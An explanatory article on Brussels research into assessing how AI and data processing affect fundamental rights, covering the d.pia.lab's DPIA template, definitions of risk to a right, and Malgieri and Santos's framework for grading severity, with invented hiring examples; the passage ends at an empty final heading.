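# Brussels Privacy Hub research on assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights

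## The researchers and the two assessments that EU law requires

The Brussels Privacy Hub is a research centre for privacy and data protection at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). Since 2023 some of its members have also campaigned for a law requiring organisations to assess how an AI system may affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Article 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires certain organisations to carry out such a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), although a 2026 amendment postponed the obligation to December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk.

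The Brussels Laboratory for Data Protection & Privacy Impact Assessments (d.pia.lab), a second group at the same university, has worked for longer on how to carry out such assessments. The two groups share a building and a parent body and have some friends in common, so it is easy to credit one with the other's work.

### Two groups under one roof

Both groups are part of the VUB law faculty's research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS), which dates from 2003. LSTS's *About us* page lists them side by side, along with a cybersecurity lab and a lab for health and ageing law, so neither is a branch of the other.

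The Hub covers the wider subject of privacy and data protection. The legal scholars Paul De Hert and Christopher Kuner founded it, according to Católica Law's *Paul De Hert* profile. Much of its work involves bringing together regulators, academics, companies and campaigners. In May 2025, it ran a workshop with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights at CPDP, a privacy and data protection conference in Brussels. According to CPDP's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the AI Act* page, the workshop was meant to test a draft FRIA method with public officials and civil society groups, in the hope of influencing the official template that the European Commission's AI Office has to produce. The programme VUB published for the Hub's 2026 summer school included a visit to the AI Office.

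The Brussels Privacy Hub reported, on a website it retired in May 2022, that it relied mainly on LSTS's resources, research projects and private donations, with further income from training. It said that Google had been its largest private donor, and that it accepted donations only as unrestricted gifts and refused grants that limited its research. That account predates the campaign on the AI Act.

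The d.pia.lab has a narrower subject, impact assessment itself. The lab says it has existed since November 2015 and combines research with training and policy advice, drawing mainly on law but also on philosophy, ethics and the social study of science. One of its first projects, which ran from 2015 to 2019, examined the meaning of a "risk to a right", a phrase that joins two ideas lawyers had usually kept apart. A current project, due to end in 2027, is about the people who carry out assessments. On the lab's *Current projects* page, the researchers explain that risk assessments can give an "illusion of scientific evidence" when experts make them in private and with the usual mental shortcuts and biases. The lab typically produces methods, templates and comments on official drafts.

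The Hub and the d.pia.lab are in regular contact. The lab has offered free tickets to the Hub's summer school to reward people for taking part in one of the lab's studies. In April 2025 it also hosted a seminar by Gianclaudio Malgieri of the Hub and the legal scholar Cristiana Santos on the severity of effects on rights, though this does not make their work the lab's own.

### The people

Malgieri is associate professor of law and technology at Leiden University in the Netherlands and took his doctorate at LSTS, according to the university's *Gianclaudio Malgieri* page. He was co-director of the Hub when it launched its 2023 appeal for a strong FRIA duty, and still held the post at the time of the 2025 workshop. Some university pages still list him as co-director, but CPDP's *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, which appears to be his most recent conference biography, lists him as the Hub's honorary director.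 Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, a professor of IT law, became co-director in 2023, according to the University of Southampton, and held the post in May 2026, when she spoke at the opening of the CPDP conference.

Vincenzo Tiani, a lawyer and doctoral candidate at VUB, coordinates the Hub's programme and publicity. According to LSTS's *Vincenzo Tiani* page, he has also advised the office of Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament. This connection is relevant to the appeal, which defended the Parliament's version of the FRIA against governments that might have weakened it.

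Alessandro Mantelero is a collaborator from outside the Hub who teaches private law and technology law at the Polytechnic University of Turin. According to the university, the European Commission's research department asked him in 2023 to draft guidance on FRIAs for the ethics review of AI research. He launched the appeal with Malgieri and Tiani, according to the Hub's announcement, which Daniela Tafani circulated under the title *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment*. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origins of the duty and sets out elements for a model template. He wrote it as a Turin academic, and it is not a Hub publication.

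Niels van Dijk directs the d.pia.lab and, according to LSTS's *Niels Van Dijk* page, is associate professor of legal philosophy and legal sociology at VUB. He was one of more than 150 academics, by the d.pia.lab's count, who signed the Hub's appeal. This is probably the clearest sign that the Hub and the d.pia.lab wanted the same law, although they have done their research separately.

Dariusz Kloza co-founded the d.pia.lab and worked at LSTS from 2011 to 2021. He is now a senior researcher at Ghent University and a part-time data protection expert at the law firm Van Bael & Bellis. The DPIA template that he and six colleagues published in 2020 is d.pia.lab work. He wrote his 2025 article, *What could possibly go wrong?*, outside the lab with two lawyers from the firm. It proposes a typology of the bad consequences of data processing.

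### What an impact assessment is

An impact assessment is a structured examination, made before an activity starts, of what the activity may do to people and how to prevent harm. It is done early so that its findings can still affect the decision. A hospital that has not yet bought a system, for example, can choose a different one or none. But much of the information does not exist at that stage, so the assessors have to work partly from estimates.

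The idea came into European data protection law from several sources. In 2011 and 2012, before the d.pia.lab existed, the EU-funded project PIAF reviewed how seven jurisdictions, among them Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, assessed the effects of new projects on privacy, and looked for elements that the EU could use. The GDPR then made the practice a legal duty.

**The DPIA.** The duty to make a DPIA falls on the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 35 of the GDPR applies whenever the processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and it gives three examples:

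- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, where it leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data about criminal convictions
- systematic monitoring of a public area on a large scale

National data protection authorities publish lists of further cases that require a DPIA, and may publish lists of exemptions. In *Data protection impact assessment in the European Union* (2020), Kloza, Calvi and colleagues provide a template that turns these rules into a screening step. The organisation first checks whether it will process personal data at all. If not, the GDPR does not apply and no DPIA is required. If so, and if the risk is high, the controller must finish the assessment before the processing begins. It may give the work to its own staff or to a consultancy, but it stays legally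 responsible for the result. If the assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot sufficiently reduce, the controller must consult the data protection authority before it goes ahead. A DPIA helps the controller find and reduce risks in advance, and gives it a record to show that it took the law seriously.

A FRIA uses a broader standard, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is the EU's bill of rights and has the same legal force as the EU treaties. It protects private life (Article 7) and personal data (Article 8), but also human dignity, freedom of expression and assembly, equality between women and men, the rights of the child, and the right to an effective remedy before a court. Members of the d.pia.lab have some doubts about whether it suits this purpose. In *Contribution to "targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk"*, Calvi,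 Casiraghi and colleagues (2025) told the European Commission that the Charter has only limited "horizontal" effect, so people can seldom rely on it directly against a private company. They added that it leaves some rights undeveloped. For example, it treats environmental protection as a principle, while some member states recognise a right to a healthy environment. They also asked whether an assessor should count rights that appear only in ordinary EU legislation, such as a consumer's right to withdraw from a purchase.

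The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority and is often also the data controller under the GDPR. A software company that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and a city council that buys the program to fill vacancies is a deployer. The Act imposes its strictest duties short of a ban on high-risk AI systems. Some of these are regulated products or safety components of such products. Others have uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, student assessment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

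Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires only some deployers of Annex III systems to make a **FRIA**: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt. The deployer has to make the assessment before it first uses the system, and update it when the facts change. The assessment is meant to identify who the system may harm in the particular setting where it will be used, and to decide what to do about it. Unlike a DPIA, a FRIA does not depend on whether the system handles personal data.

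Providers already have to manage risks under Article 9 of the Act. In a 2023 legal opinion on the draft law, the consultancy AWO argued that deployers should have a duty too, because providers cannot fully assess how a system may endanger rights once it is in use. The same program may do much more harm in one office than in another. In a 2025 report on high-risk AI, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that providers were generally aware of risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but that many did not consider the wider effects on fundamental rights.

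### A secure system that ranks people unfairly

A hypothetical case shows how the two assessments can produce different results. A public hospital buys software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. The hospital encrypts the applications, lets only the recruitment team see them, tells applicants how it uses their data and deletes the files on schedule. But the software was trained on the hospital's past hiring decisions, and it marks down anyone with an employment gap of more than a year.

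Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for 50 interviews. Forty of the women and ten of the men have such a gap, many of the women because they were looking after children. The software puts all fifty at the bottom of the list. If it treats the remaining 60 women and 90 men alike, about 20 of the 100 women and 30 of the 100 men get an interview, even though no data leaked and the program never recorded anyone's sex. Under EU equality law, this is indirect discrimination unless the hospital can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

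A DPIA that concentrated on the security and proper handling of the data could miss all of this, but a FRIA should not, since it starts from the people the system affects. Calvi and colleagues write that a system may comply with the GDPR and still affect other fundamental rights. They want the FRIA to build on the DPIA, so that a deployer can attach a valid DPIA for the right to data protection and concentrate on the other rights. A FRIA can also give the deployer a reason to reopen the DPIA. For example, to check whether women end up lower on the list, the hospital may have to start recording applicants' sex, which is new processing.

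A conscientious team could, however, find the problem using only a DPIA, because Article 35 of the GDPR refers to rights and freedoms in general, the GDPR requires processing to be fair, and its preamble mentions discrimination among the harms that processing can cause. If FRA is right, discrimination is also one of the risks that providers tend to know about, so the case for a separate assessment may be stronger for rights they are less likely to think of. The FRIA also has a gap. If a private supermarket chain bought the same software to choose its cashiers, it would very probably need a DPIA, but Article 27 would not require it to carry out a FRIA.

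### What the assessor has to do

Once an organisation knows which assessment it must make, the person responsible, or more often a team, first has to find out what the system will do, whom it will affect and which of their rights are at stake. Others hold much of this information. Calvi and colleagues point out that deployers may lack the technical capacity to assess risks on their own and often depend on the provider's documents. They also ask for clearer guidance on when to consult the people affected.

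The assessor then has to make judgements. According to PANELFIT, a project that wrote guidelines on data protection, the European data protection authorities' guidance on DPIAs places the assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate before the assessment of risks. Assessors usually judge risks by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Calvi and colleagues doubt that this is enough for a FRIA, because rights can conflict and the deployer may have to choose which to put first. In the hospital's case, the check that would protect women from discrimination requires more personal information from every applicant.

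Finally, the team has to write down its answers so that somebody else can test them. Kloza and colleagues ask assessors to give reasons for each answer, whether or not the organisation meets the criterion. If the hospital rated the risk of discrimination as "low", it would also have to explain how it reached that rating, what information it used, and what it will do if the rating is wrong.

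## Finding the risks to rights: the d.pia.lab's method

A hospital that rates the risk of discrimination as "low" needs to know what that risk means, but the GDPR gives it little help. Böröcz (2016), in *Risk to the Right to the Protection of Personal Data*, counted 75 uses of the word "risk" in the regulation but found no explanation of what a risk to a right is or how to assess one. He was then at the d.pia.lab, where several researchers were working on the same problem.

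### Joining risks to rights

Engineers and insurers usually assess risk by asking how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Lawyers usually ask whether an organisation has respected or violated a right, and they settle the answer by argument, if necessary before a judge. In *A risk to a right?* (2016), Niels van Dijk, Raphaël Gellert and Kjetil Rommetveit warned that merging risk and rights could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict. They also said that the DPIA, as then planned, might itself pose a risk to privacy and data protection.

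For example, if the assessors of the hospital's recruitment software give discrimination a score of 4 out of 16, managers can compare that score with the cost of fixing the software and decide to accept the risk. But a woman whom the software marked down for a career break would argue in court that the hospital had treated her unlawfully, whatever the score, and the hospital would have to justify its rule. Rights law can require a justification for any interference, meaning any effect on a right, however slight, while risk management may accept a small risk without further defence.

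Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit looked for lessons in environmental governance and in the courts, where people already deal with risks and rights together, though in different ways. Later work on the DPIA draws on both. EU environmental law requires developers to describe a project's likely effects on the environment, and Kloza, Thibaut D'hulst and Malik Aouadi use this parallel to explain that a DPIA is about dangers to people, not the organisation's risk of a fine. The d.pia.lab took the tests that judges use to decide whether an interference is lawful from human rights law and built them into its report template.

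Böröcz tried to join the two ideas more directly. He treated "risk" as a neutral word that covers good and bad outcomes, even certain ones. He argued that processing someone's personal data limits that person's right, and that this limitation can itself count as a risk, which becomes legitimate if it meets the Charter's conditions. His approach keeps the legal question but greatly broadens the meaning of "risk". The hospital's software will put every applicant with a long career break at the bottom of the list, so the outcome involves little chance. The open question is whether the hospital can justify it. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi consider describing consequences that are certain to happen as risks a common mistake in practice.

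### A lawful system that still does harm

Gellert later defined the risk more narrowly, as non-compliance, or the chance that an organisation will break the GDPR's rules. It is easier for a lawyer to check whether the hospital has a legal basis for using the data, or keeps files for too long, than for anyone to estimate how many applicants will suffer and how badly. Breaking the rules also often leads to harm.

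People can suffer even when an organisation follows the rules, as the hospital's applicants might. An assessor who treats non-compliance as the only risk will check the hospital's legal basis, its notices to applicants and its deletion dates, and find very little risk.

One could defend Gellert's view by appealing to the GDPR's fairness requirement, which a discriminatory system arguably breaches. This defence probably works, but it makes the definition much less simple, because the assessor must find out what the processing does to the applicants before judging whether it is fair. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi side with scholars who think the compliance reading conflicts with both the wording of the GDPR and the purpose of the concept.

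### The eleven steps

The d.pia.lab developed its procedure in three policy briefs. *Data protection impact assessments in the European Union* (2017), by Kloza, van Dijk, Gellert and four others, described good practice for impact assessments in any field. It also recommended that the EU widen the duty to carry out a DPIA, develop methods for it, and set up reference centres at the data protection authorities. A 2019 brief proposed a general method and adapted it to the GDPR. According to FRC, another VUB research group, this brief was meant to clarify how to judge impacts and how to involve the people concerned, the two most contentious points.

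The 2020 brief by Kloza and colleagues turned the method into a template that assessors fill in as they go and that becomes their final report. The lab held a public consultation on the draft that summer, and LSTS notes that an editable version is also available. The template has eleven steps. Steps 1 to 3 prepare the assessment, and Steps 4 to 6 carry it out. Steps 7 and 8 apply only under certain conditions, while Steps A to C run throughout the process.

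| Step | What the assessors or the controller do | What they write down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening (threshold analysis) | Check whether the law requires a DPIA | A description of about one page, and the answer with reasons |
| 2. Scoping | Choose the rights and laws to test against, the groups to consult and the techniques to use | Which of these apply, and why |
| 3. Planning and preparation | Set the limits of acceptable risk, the budget, the deadlines and the team | A working plan, including what will trigger a revision |
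| 4. Systematic description | Describe the planned processing in full | Purposes, data, data flows, security and suppliers |
| 5. Appraisal of impacts | Judge necessity, proportionality and risk | A finding on each principle and a level for each risk |
| 6. Recommendations | Propose measures, which the controller accepts, changes or rejects | Who will do what and by when, and the controller's reasons |
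| 7. Prior consultation with a supervisory authority | Seek the data protection authority's advice if a high risk remains | The question, the reply and the controller's decision |
| 8. Revisiting | Decide whether to repeat the assessment, in whole or in part | What has changed |
| A. Stakeholder involvement | Consult the people concerned | Information given, views received and reasons for rejecting any |
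| B. Quality control | Check the assessment, from inside or outside the organisation | Feedback and the response to it |
| C. Documentation | Keep a record of the whole process | A log of activities, with drafts and attachments |

Much depends on Step 3, in which the controller sets the scales for likelihood and severity and the highest level of risk it will accept. Setting these in advance makes it harder to move the limit once the results are known, but it also lets the organisation that wants the software decide how much risk other people should bear. Kloza and colleagues offer some protection against this by requiring the controller to justify its limit and barring the assessors from taking instructions.

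**Who is consulted.** Inside the organisation, the assessors may consult the data protection officer, the security and legal staff, employees and trade unions. Outside it, they start with the people whose data the organisation will use, including children and vulnerable people, and with groups that represent them. The template also includes people the system may affect even if it does not use their data. The hospital might therefore talk to job applicants, a nurses' union, a group for working parents and perhaps patients. It could use anything from a questionnaire to a citizens' jury.

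The GDPR requires consultation only "where appropriate", and it does not give the people consulted a veto. Under the template, assessors may reject the views they receive if they explain why, and they must also explain a decision to consult nobody. They report on the consultation after each phase. Early on, they need to know whether the scope is right, and later whether they have judged the impacts correctly.

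**How the assessors judge impacts.** In Step 5, the template keeps the legal questions and the risk scores in separate tables. The assessors first test each processing operation against the GDPR's own principles, such as fairness, accuracy and using no more data than necessary. They can then apply the conditions that the Charter sets for limiting a right. For the hospital's software, these would lead to questions like the following:

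- Legality: does a sufficiently clear law allow the hospital to do this?
- Essence: can applicants still exercise their rights at all?
- Legitimacy: is the hospital pursuing a legitimate aim, such as finding competent nurses?
- Suitability: does a career break say anything about how well someone nurses?
- Necessity: could the hospital ask about recent clinical experience instead?
- Proportionality in the strict sense: does the gain for patients justify what the applicants lose?

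The software would probably fail on suitability or necessity, whatever its risk score. But Kloza and colleagues treat this set of questions as optional because the GDPR does not expressly require it, and they suggest it may be relevant only to some controllers or kinds of processing, such as tasks in the public interest. A team that completed only the compulsory parts could skip the questions most likely to expose the hospital's problem.

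The assessors then combine each risk's likelihood and severity, for example by multiplying them. If both scales run from 1 to 4, an almost certain minor annoyance (4 × 1) gets the same score as a remote chance of ruin (1 × 4). The hospital cannot tell from the score alone which to deal with first, and the template includes little guidance on judging severity.

**Decision and revision.** The assessors can recommend that the controller go ahead, change the plan or cancel it, and the controller's leadership decides. If a high risk remains and the controller consults the data protection authority, the authority has eight weeks to object in writing, plus six more in complex cases. It can pause the deadline while it waits for information.

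The controller has to review the assessment at least when the level of risk changes. This might happen because the hospital starts using the software to hire doctors. Kloza and colleagues give changes in the law and public pressure as other examples. The controller may also review the assessment every six months or every year. Kloza and colleagues consider it best practice to publish at least parts of the report, and to publish a new version after each revision.

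The template's authors said in 2020 that it still needed testing and that someone had to draw up lists of possible risks and of measures against them.

### A catalogue of what can go wrong

Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi begin such a list. Based on the text of the GDPR, they define a risk to a right as a negative consequence of data processing that may or may not occur, and that could cause people physical, material or non-material damage. Because this definition leaves out much of what can go wrong, they also use the broader term "negative consequences" and sort these by who bears them.

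Under the GDPR, only consequences for individuals count as risks to rights. Consequences for the organisation processing the data, such as fines, claims for damages or criminal penalties, do not count, and neither does damage to elections, public debate, public health, the economy or the environment. Some consequences for individuals are substantive, such as physical injury, distress, financial loss, a damaged reputation, discrimination, manipulation, or a "chilling effect", when people stop doing lawful things because they feel watched. Others are formal. A formal consequence is an infringement, meaning a breach of a specific legal rule that puts the right into practice. If the hospital ignored an applicant's request to see her file, that would count even if she lost nothing by it. Part of Gellert's idea therefore remains in the method, since an infringement is one kind of risk to a right,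 though not the only kind.

The d.pia.lab proposes looking for a project's risks in two ways. First, a varied group of assessors tries to think of concrete examples in each category of the typology. This can bring up dangers that nobody has met before, but people tend to think of whatever comes to mind most easily. The assessors therefore also search an inventory of known consequences, using labels such as the type of data, the technology and the people affected. One sample entry, abduction, comes from a case before the Court of Justice of the EU about a public register of company owners, where the feared consequence was that an owner and his family would be kidnapped while travelling or staying in Africa. A team planning such a register might easily overlook this risk.

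Many of the examples come from court judgments. The authors counted 181 judgments by the Court on data protection, 90 of which mention risk. In one, the Court found that publishing drivers' penalty points could lead to social disapproval and stigma. An inventory that relied mainly on judgments would over-represent harms that people have already taken to court, so the authors want to add news reports, studies of future technology, organisations' own experience and even dystopian fiction. The inventory is still a proposal, and the authors suggest making it a moderated wiki, which academics or the EU's data protection bodies could run. They cite the public database of environmental impact statements in the United States as a precedent.

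According to Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi, identifying risks is a duty of effort ("obligation of means"), not of result. An organisation has to take reasonable steps, given the nature, scope, context and purposes of its processing, but it is not liable merely because it missed a risk that later causes harm. They argue that nobody can foresee everything, and that a regulator who examines an assessment after an accident has the benefit of hindsight.

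This seems reasonable, since no organisation could foresee every harm, but it doesn't excuse a careless assessment. It also makes the written record more important, because an organisation has to be able to show what it did. In 2022, the Belgian data protection authority fined two airports because their DPIAs were inadequate, and both cases went to court later that year. The authors accept that an authority or a court may find that an organisation should have known about a risk. The meaning of reasonable effort is therefore likely to remain disputed, and a public inventory could raise the standard by making it harder for organisations to claim they didn't know about a risk.

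### From personal data to AI

Members of the lab were applying impact assessment to AI before the EU had finished the AI Act. In June 2023, Alessandra Calvi and Dimitris Kotzinos presented *Enhancing AI fairness through impact assessment in the European Union*, which approaches the subject from law and computer science. The d.pia.lab reports that the paper won a best paper award at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

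By July 2025 the Act was law, and its central terms were causing the same problems as the GDPR's. Calvi and colleagues told the European Commission that it was still unclear what counts as a risk to fundamental rights, although providers' duty to manage risks depends on it. They asked for examples and a more detailed method for assessing how far a system interferes with a right.

They also found an inconsistency between Article 9 of the Act and its preamble. As they read it, Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but to take measures only against risks that arise when people use a system as intended. The preamble suggests that providers must deal with both. If the provider of the hospital's software intends its ranking as advice, but busy recruiters reject everyone in the bottom half, the narrower reading would require the provider to evaluate this risk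 but might not require it to act. The researchers also asked when a risk that first appears after a system is on the market becomes "known and reasonably foreseeable".

Some of their questions were about which systems count as high-risk. Data must be able to identify a particular person to count as biometric under the GDPR, but not under the AI Act. The Act also leaves biometric authentication, such as checking a fingerprint to confirm who someone is, off its high-risk list, although the GDPR treats the data involved as sensitive. The lab asked whether the two laws therefore protect people inconsistently.

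The response recommends FRIAs much like the lab's DPIAs, with assessors from several disciplines, set criteria for revision and a form that software cannot complete by itself. It goes further than the 2020 template by having assessors consider how characteristics such as sex, race, disability and social status combine, and how several AI systems in one organisation may add to each other's effects. For example, recruitment software might disadvantage a nurse who has taken a career break, and other software might do so again when allocating training places.

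Two of its examples show the limits of data protection methods. In Canada, according to Calvi and colleagues, an AI system for monitoring food safety failed to flag an outbreak, and the delay led to hospitalisations and deaths. Such a system may use no personal data. Gellert's definition therefore cannot simply be applied to AI, although this does not refute it as a definition for the GDPR.

The other example is from Finland, where the migration authority introduced automated decisions on permanent residence permits despite objections from civil society groups, including some that the response's contributors work with. The researchers suggest public participation should be binding in cases like this. That would be a considerable change from their colleagues' 2020 template, which lets an organisation reject such objections, record its reasons and proceed.

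### Can a risk assessment be objective?

The preamble to the GDPR calls for an objective assessment of risk. In 2020, Kloza and colleagues doubted that this was always possible, because assessors often cannot say how likely a harm is or what form it will take. They wanted assessors to consider how the people concerned see the risk. A hospital manager and a nurse returning to work after five years may well disagree about how serious it is to lose an interview, and more data about the software would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

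The lab's current project on risk takes up this problem. The lab first advertised it as "Risk as a subjective phenomenon", with a focus on cognitive science, and later replaced "subjective" with "non-objective" and added legal and social science. According to the d.pia.lab, the researchers are asking whether an objective assessment is possible and, if not, what that would mean for fundamental rights and for the people taking part. They are comparing how courts and data protection authorities deal with risk, what psychologists have found about how people perceive it, and how social scientists have criticised the idea of measuring it.

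The lab advertised a doctoral post in empirical legal research for the project, and between March 2024 and April 2025 it announced four seminars. Gellert and van Dijk gave the first two, and Felix Bieker spoke at the third about risk in the GDPR and the AI Act. The lab has not yet announced results from the project. It would be useful to give several trained teams the same file, such as the hospital's, and compare their scores. If the scores differed widely, an organisation's written reasons would deserve more weight than its scores.

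## Judging how severe an interference with a right is

Two teams using the d.pia.lab's template could agree that a system may discriminate but have no common way to judge how severe the discrimination would be. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) lists factors they could consider. Malgieri was co-director of the Brussels Privacy Hub at the time, but the article lists his affiliation as Leiden University and Cristiana Santos's as Utrecht University. Dutch research funders also paid for part of the work, so it is better described as work by a Hub member than as a Hub publication.

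### Why grade interferences

Malgieri and Santos find the two usual ways of judging severity inadequate. One is to measure harm. Courts can put a figure on lost income, and doctors can judge how bad an injury is, but few other losses are as easy to measure. An assessor who looks only for harm will therefore tend to notice financial and medical harm but overlook effects on dignity or on whole communities. If a council secretly read its employees' private messages and did nothing with them, such an assessor might find no harm at all.

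The other way is to ask whether an organisation has violated a right. An intrusion on the employees' privacy then counts even if they lose nothing by it. But the answer is yes or no, and under EU law organisations must judge how severe a risk is, which is a matter of degree.

Malgieri and Santos grade interferences from trivial contact with a right up to a **violation**, which is an interference that a court would hold to be an unlawful breach of the right. They distinguish a violation from an infringement, which is the breach of a specific rule, such as an article of the GDPR.

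The authors illustrate the scale of severity with the right to private life. Staring at someone in a crowd is perhaps a slight interference, and filming that person is more severe. Filming someone in their living room through an open window is worse still, and filming them in the toilet is among the most severe interferences. The authors think everyone would call the last a violation, and that most people would say the same about the living room. Whether filming in the crowd is a violation is harder to judge, and depends on what the law indicates, how people feel about it and what happens to the person afterwards.

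EU case law supports the idea of a scale of severity. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the Court of Justice held that retaining people's traffic and location data interfered so seriously with their rights that, among crime-fighting aims, only fighting serious crime could justify it. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it referred to "measuring the seriousness of the interference". However, the judges were weighing the interference against a government's reasons for it, after hearing both sides. The cases show that severity varies, but they are weaker evidence that an organisation can rate it reliably before using an AI system.

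### Three tiers

The assessor first looks for a rule in legislation or case law that the system might break, then judges the possible infringement in three ways.

The first tier is objective, and concerns the breach itself:

- **What the law indicates.** Some laws rank breaches, or set higher fines for the worse ones. The GDPR's maximum fine for a company is €10 million or 2% of turnover for some breaches and twice that for others. A breach also counts for more if the organisation owed the person a duty of care, as an employer or a school does.
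- **Reversibility.** Refusing to hire someone because they are gay may be irreversible. A platform that is late with a transparency report can still publish it.
- **Duration.** This covers how long the breach lasts and how often it recurs.
- **Scope.** The assessor considers how many people or cases the breach could involve, and over how wide an area.
- **Multiple infringements.** Breaking several rules is more serious if they serve different purposes. A company that fails to tell people they can withdraw their consent breaches four provisions of the GDPR, but all four have the same purpose.

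The second tier is how people perceive the breach. For society as a whole, the assessor can use expert studies, statistics and surveys. For the groups affected, particularly historically marginalised ones, the assessor should ask their members or representatives. Individuals' views count separately, whatever group they belong to. A court can hear after a breach that a claimant felt indignant or afraid, but an assessor working beforehand can only ask a sample of the people the system might affect. Malgieri and Santos note that the European Court of Human Rights also considers an applicant's own perception when it judges how serious a violation is.

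The third tier covers the consequences for people's lives. These include financial losses, such as lost income or the cost of putting things right, and lost time, such as the hours an older customer spends arguing with a chatbot about a bill. Scale is the number of people who suffer consequences, including those who never used the system. The assessor also considers how far the organisation can restore people to their earlier position. Finally, the assessor considers the effect on people's well-being, which covers health, distress, lost opportunities and social standing.

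Each parameter is rated low, medium or high. Malgieri and Santos describe the parameters as "cumulative and additive" but give no weights or formula. They want a person to consider the interference as a whole.

### A council ranks job applicants

In this invented example, a city council plans to use AI to rank applicants for office jobs. The council receives 1,200 applications a year for 60 jobs and interviews the 300 highest-ranked applicants. The ranking depends partly on how fast applicants complete an online test, and 80 applicants have a condition that slows them down, such as dyslexia or limited use of their hands.

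When the council tries the software on last year's applications, only 4 of these 80 people reach the top 300. At the average rate of one in four, 20 would have. If they were as well qualified as everyone else, the test would have deprived them of 16 interviews and, since one interviewee in five gets a job, about three jobs.

EU equality law bans disability discrimination in recruitment, so there is a possible infringement to assess. Two careful assessors, Anna and Bram, rate its severity separately.

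| Parameter | What the assessors know | Anna | Bram |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Objective:* what the law indicates | The law bans disability discrimination, and the council is a public employer | High | High |
| Reversibility of the breach | The council can redo a ranking only until it fills the jobs | High | Medium |
| Duration | One year, with four rounds of recruitment | Medium | Medium |
| Scope | 80 of 1,200 applicants, in one city | Medium | Low |
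| Multiple infringements | Possibly also the GDPR, if recruiters follow the ranking without checking it | Medium | Low |
| *Perceived:* by society | The national equality body considers such tests a serious barrier | High | High |
| By the group | 18 of 25 members of a disability group call the test a serious injustice | High | High |
| By individuals | 5 of 12 former applicants agree, and 7 call it a nuisance | Medium | Low |
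| *Consequences:* money | About three people miss a job that pays €2,400 a month | High | Medium |
| Time | Each applicant spends two hours applying | Low | Low |
| Scale | 16 people miss an interview | Medium | Low |
| Reversibility of the effects | The council could interview them in the next round, three months later | Medium | Low |
| Well-being | Lost career opportunities, and distress for some | High | Medium |

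Anna rates the severity as high, based on the law and the people most affected. Bram rates it as medium, because few people lose an interview and most of them could have another chance soon. Nothing in the framework shows that either is wrong.

Some of Bram and Anna's disagreements come from the parameters. On scope, Bram notices that only one applicant in fifteen has a relevant condition, while Anna notices that the test disadvantages nearly everyone who has one. On reversibility, Malgieri and Santos's examples could support either of them. They suggest that a discriminatory refusal to hire may be an irreversible infringement, but also that applicants rejected by biased recruitment software might fully recover from the loss of employment.

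The final rating may matter less than it seems. If the council cannot justify the speed test, it has to change the test whether the severity is medium or high. The rating is more useful for deciding which of several problems to fix first.

### Rival accounts

Mantelero would give Anna and Bram fewer headings, dividing severity into gravity and effort. Gravity is how badly the system impairs people's exercise of a right, given the effect's intensity, consequences and duration, and whether those affected are vulnerable or dependent. Effort is how hard it would be to overcome the damage and reverse it. Experts use legislation and case law to rate these from low to very high, and combine severity with likelihood to produce a risk index for each right. A good result for one right cannot make up for a bad result for another, so the council could not excuse discrimination by pointing to its excellent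 data security.

Malgieri and Santos find these elements important but too vague. They argue that "gravity" and "intensity" are nearly synonyms for severity, and that experts have little detailed guidance on how to rate them. This is fair, but their own framework also depends on somebody's judgement of what is low or high, and, like Mantelero's, it considers duration and reversibility. It adds more detailed prompts and a separate tier for the views of affected people, whereas Mantelero treats consultation as a help to the experts. His index has the practical advantage that the council could use it to compare the software with and without the speed test.

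The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave are more reluctant to rank violations. As Mantelero summarises their view of data protection, an organisation may not go ahead with processing that would clearly violate a right, so the impact assessment is for borderline cases, where the law is uncertain. Malgieri and Santos object that this gives an assessor little to judge a case by except how closely it resembles a clear violation, and that somebody still has to decide what is clear. Yeung and Bygrave's approach could still spare Anna and Bram from having to agree on a rating, because the council would have to drop the speed test if its lawyers were confident that it was unlawful.

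Mireille Hildebrandt, who leads COHUBICOL, an EU-funded research project on law and computing, rejects harm as the starting point. In *Beyond the GDPR?*, Hildebrandt (2023) contrasts fundamental rights with the law of compensation, under which a claimant must show identifiable harm. A right can be violated without harm, and in her view a risk to a right is a risk of violation. She considers the substance of rights "not computable". She also warns that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, which could happen if the council adjusted its answers until every rating was low.

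Malgieri and Santos accept much of this. They use consequences as only one tier of three, and say that an interference need not cause damage. But they think Hildebrandt's view leaves assessors unable to answer the law's questions about severity. An assessor who shared her view could still grade a risk by how likely a violation is, but would have little room to grade its severity. Malgieri and Santos chose to grade mainly by severity.

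### Objections and replies

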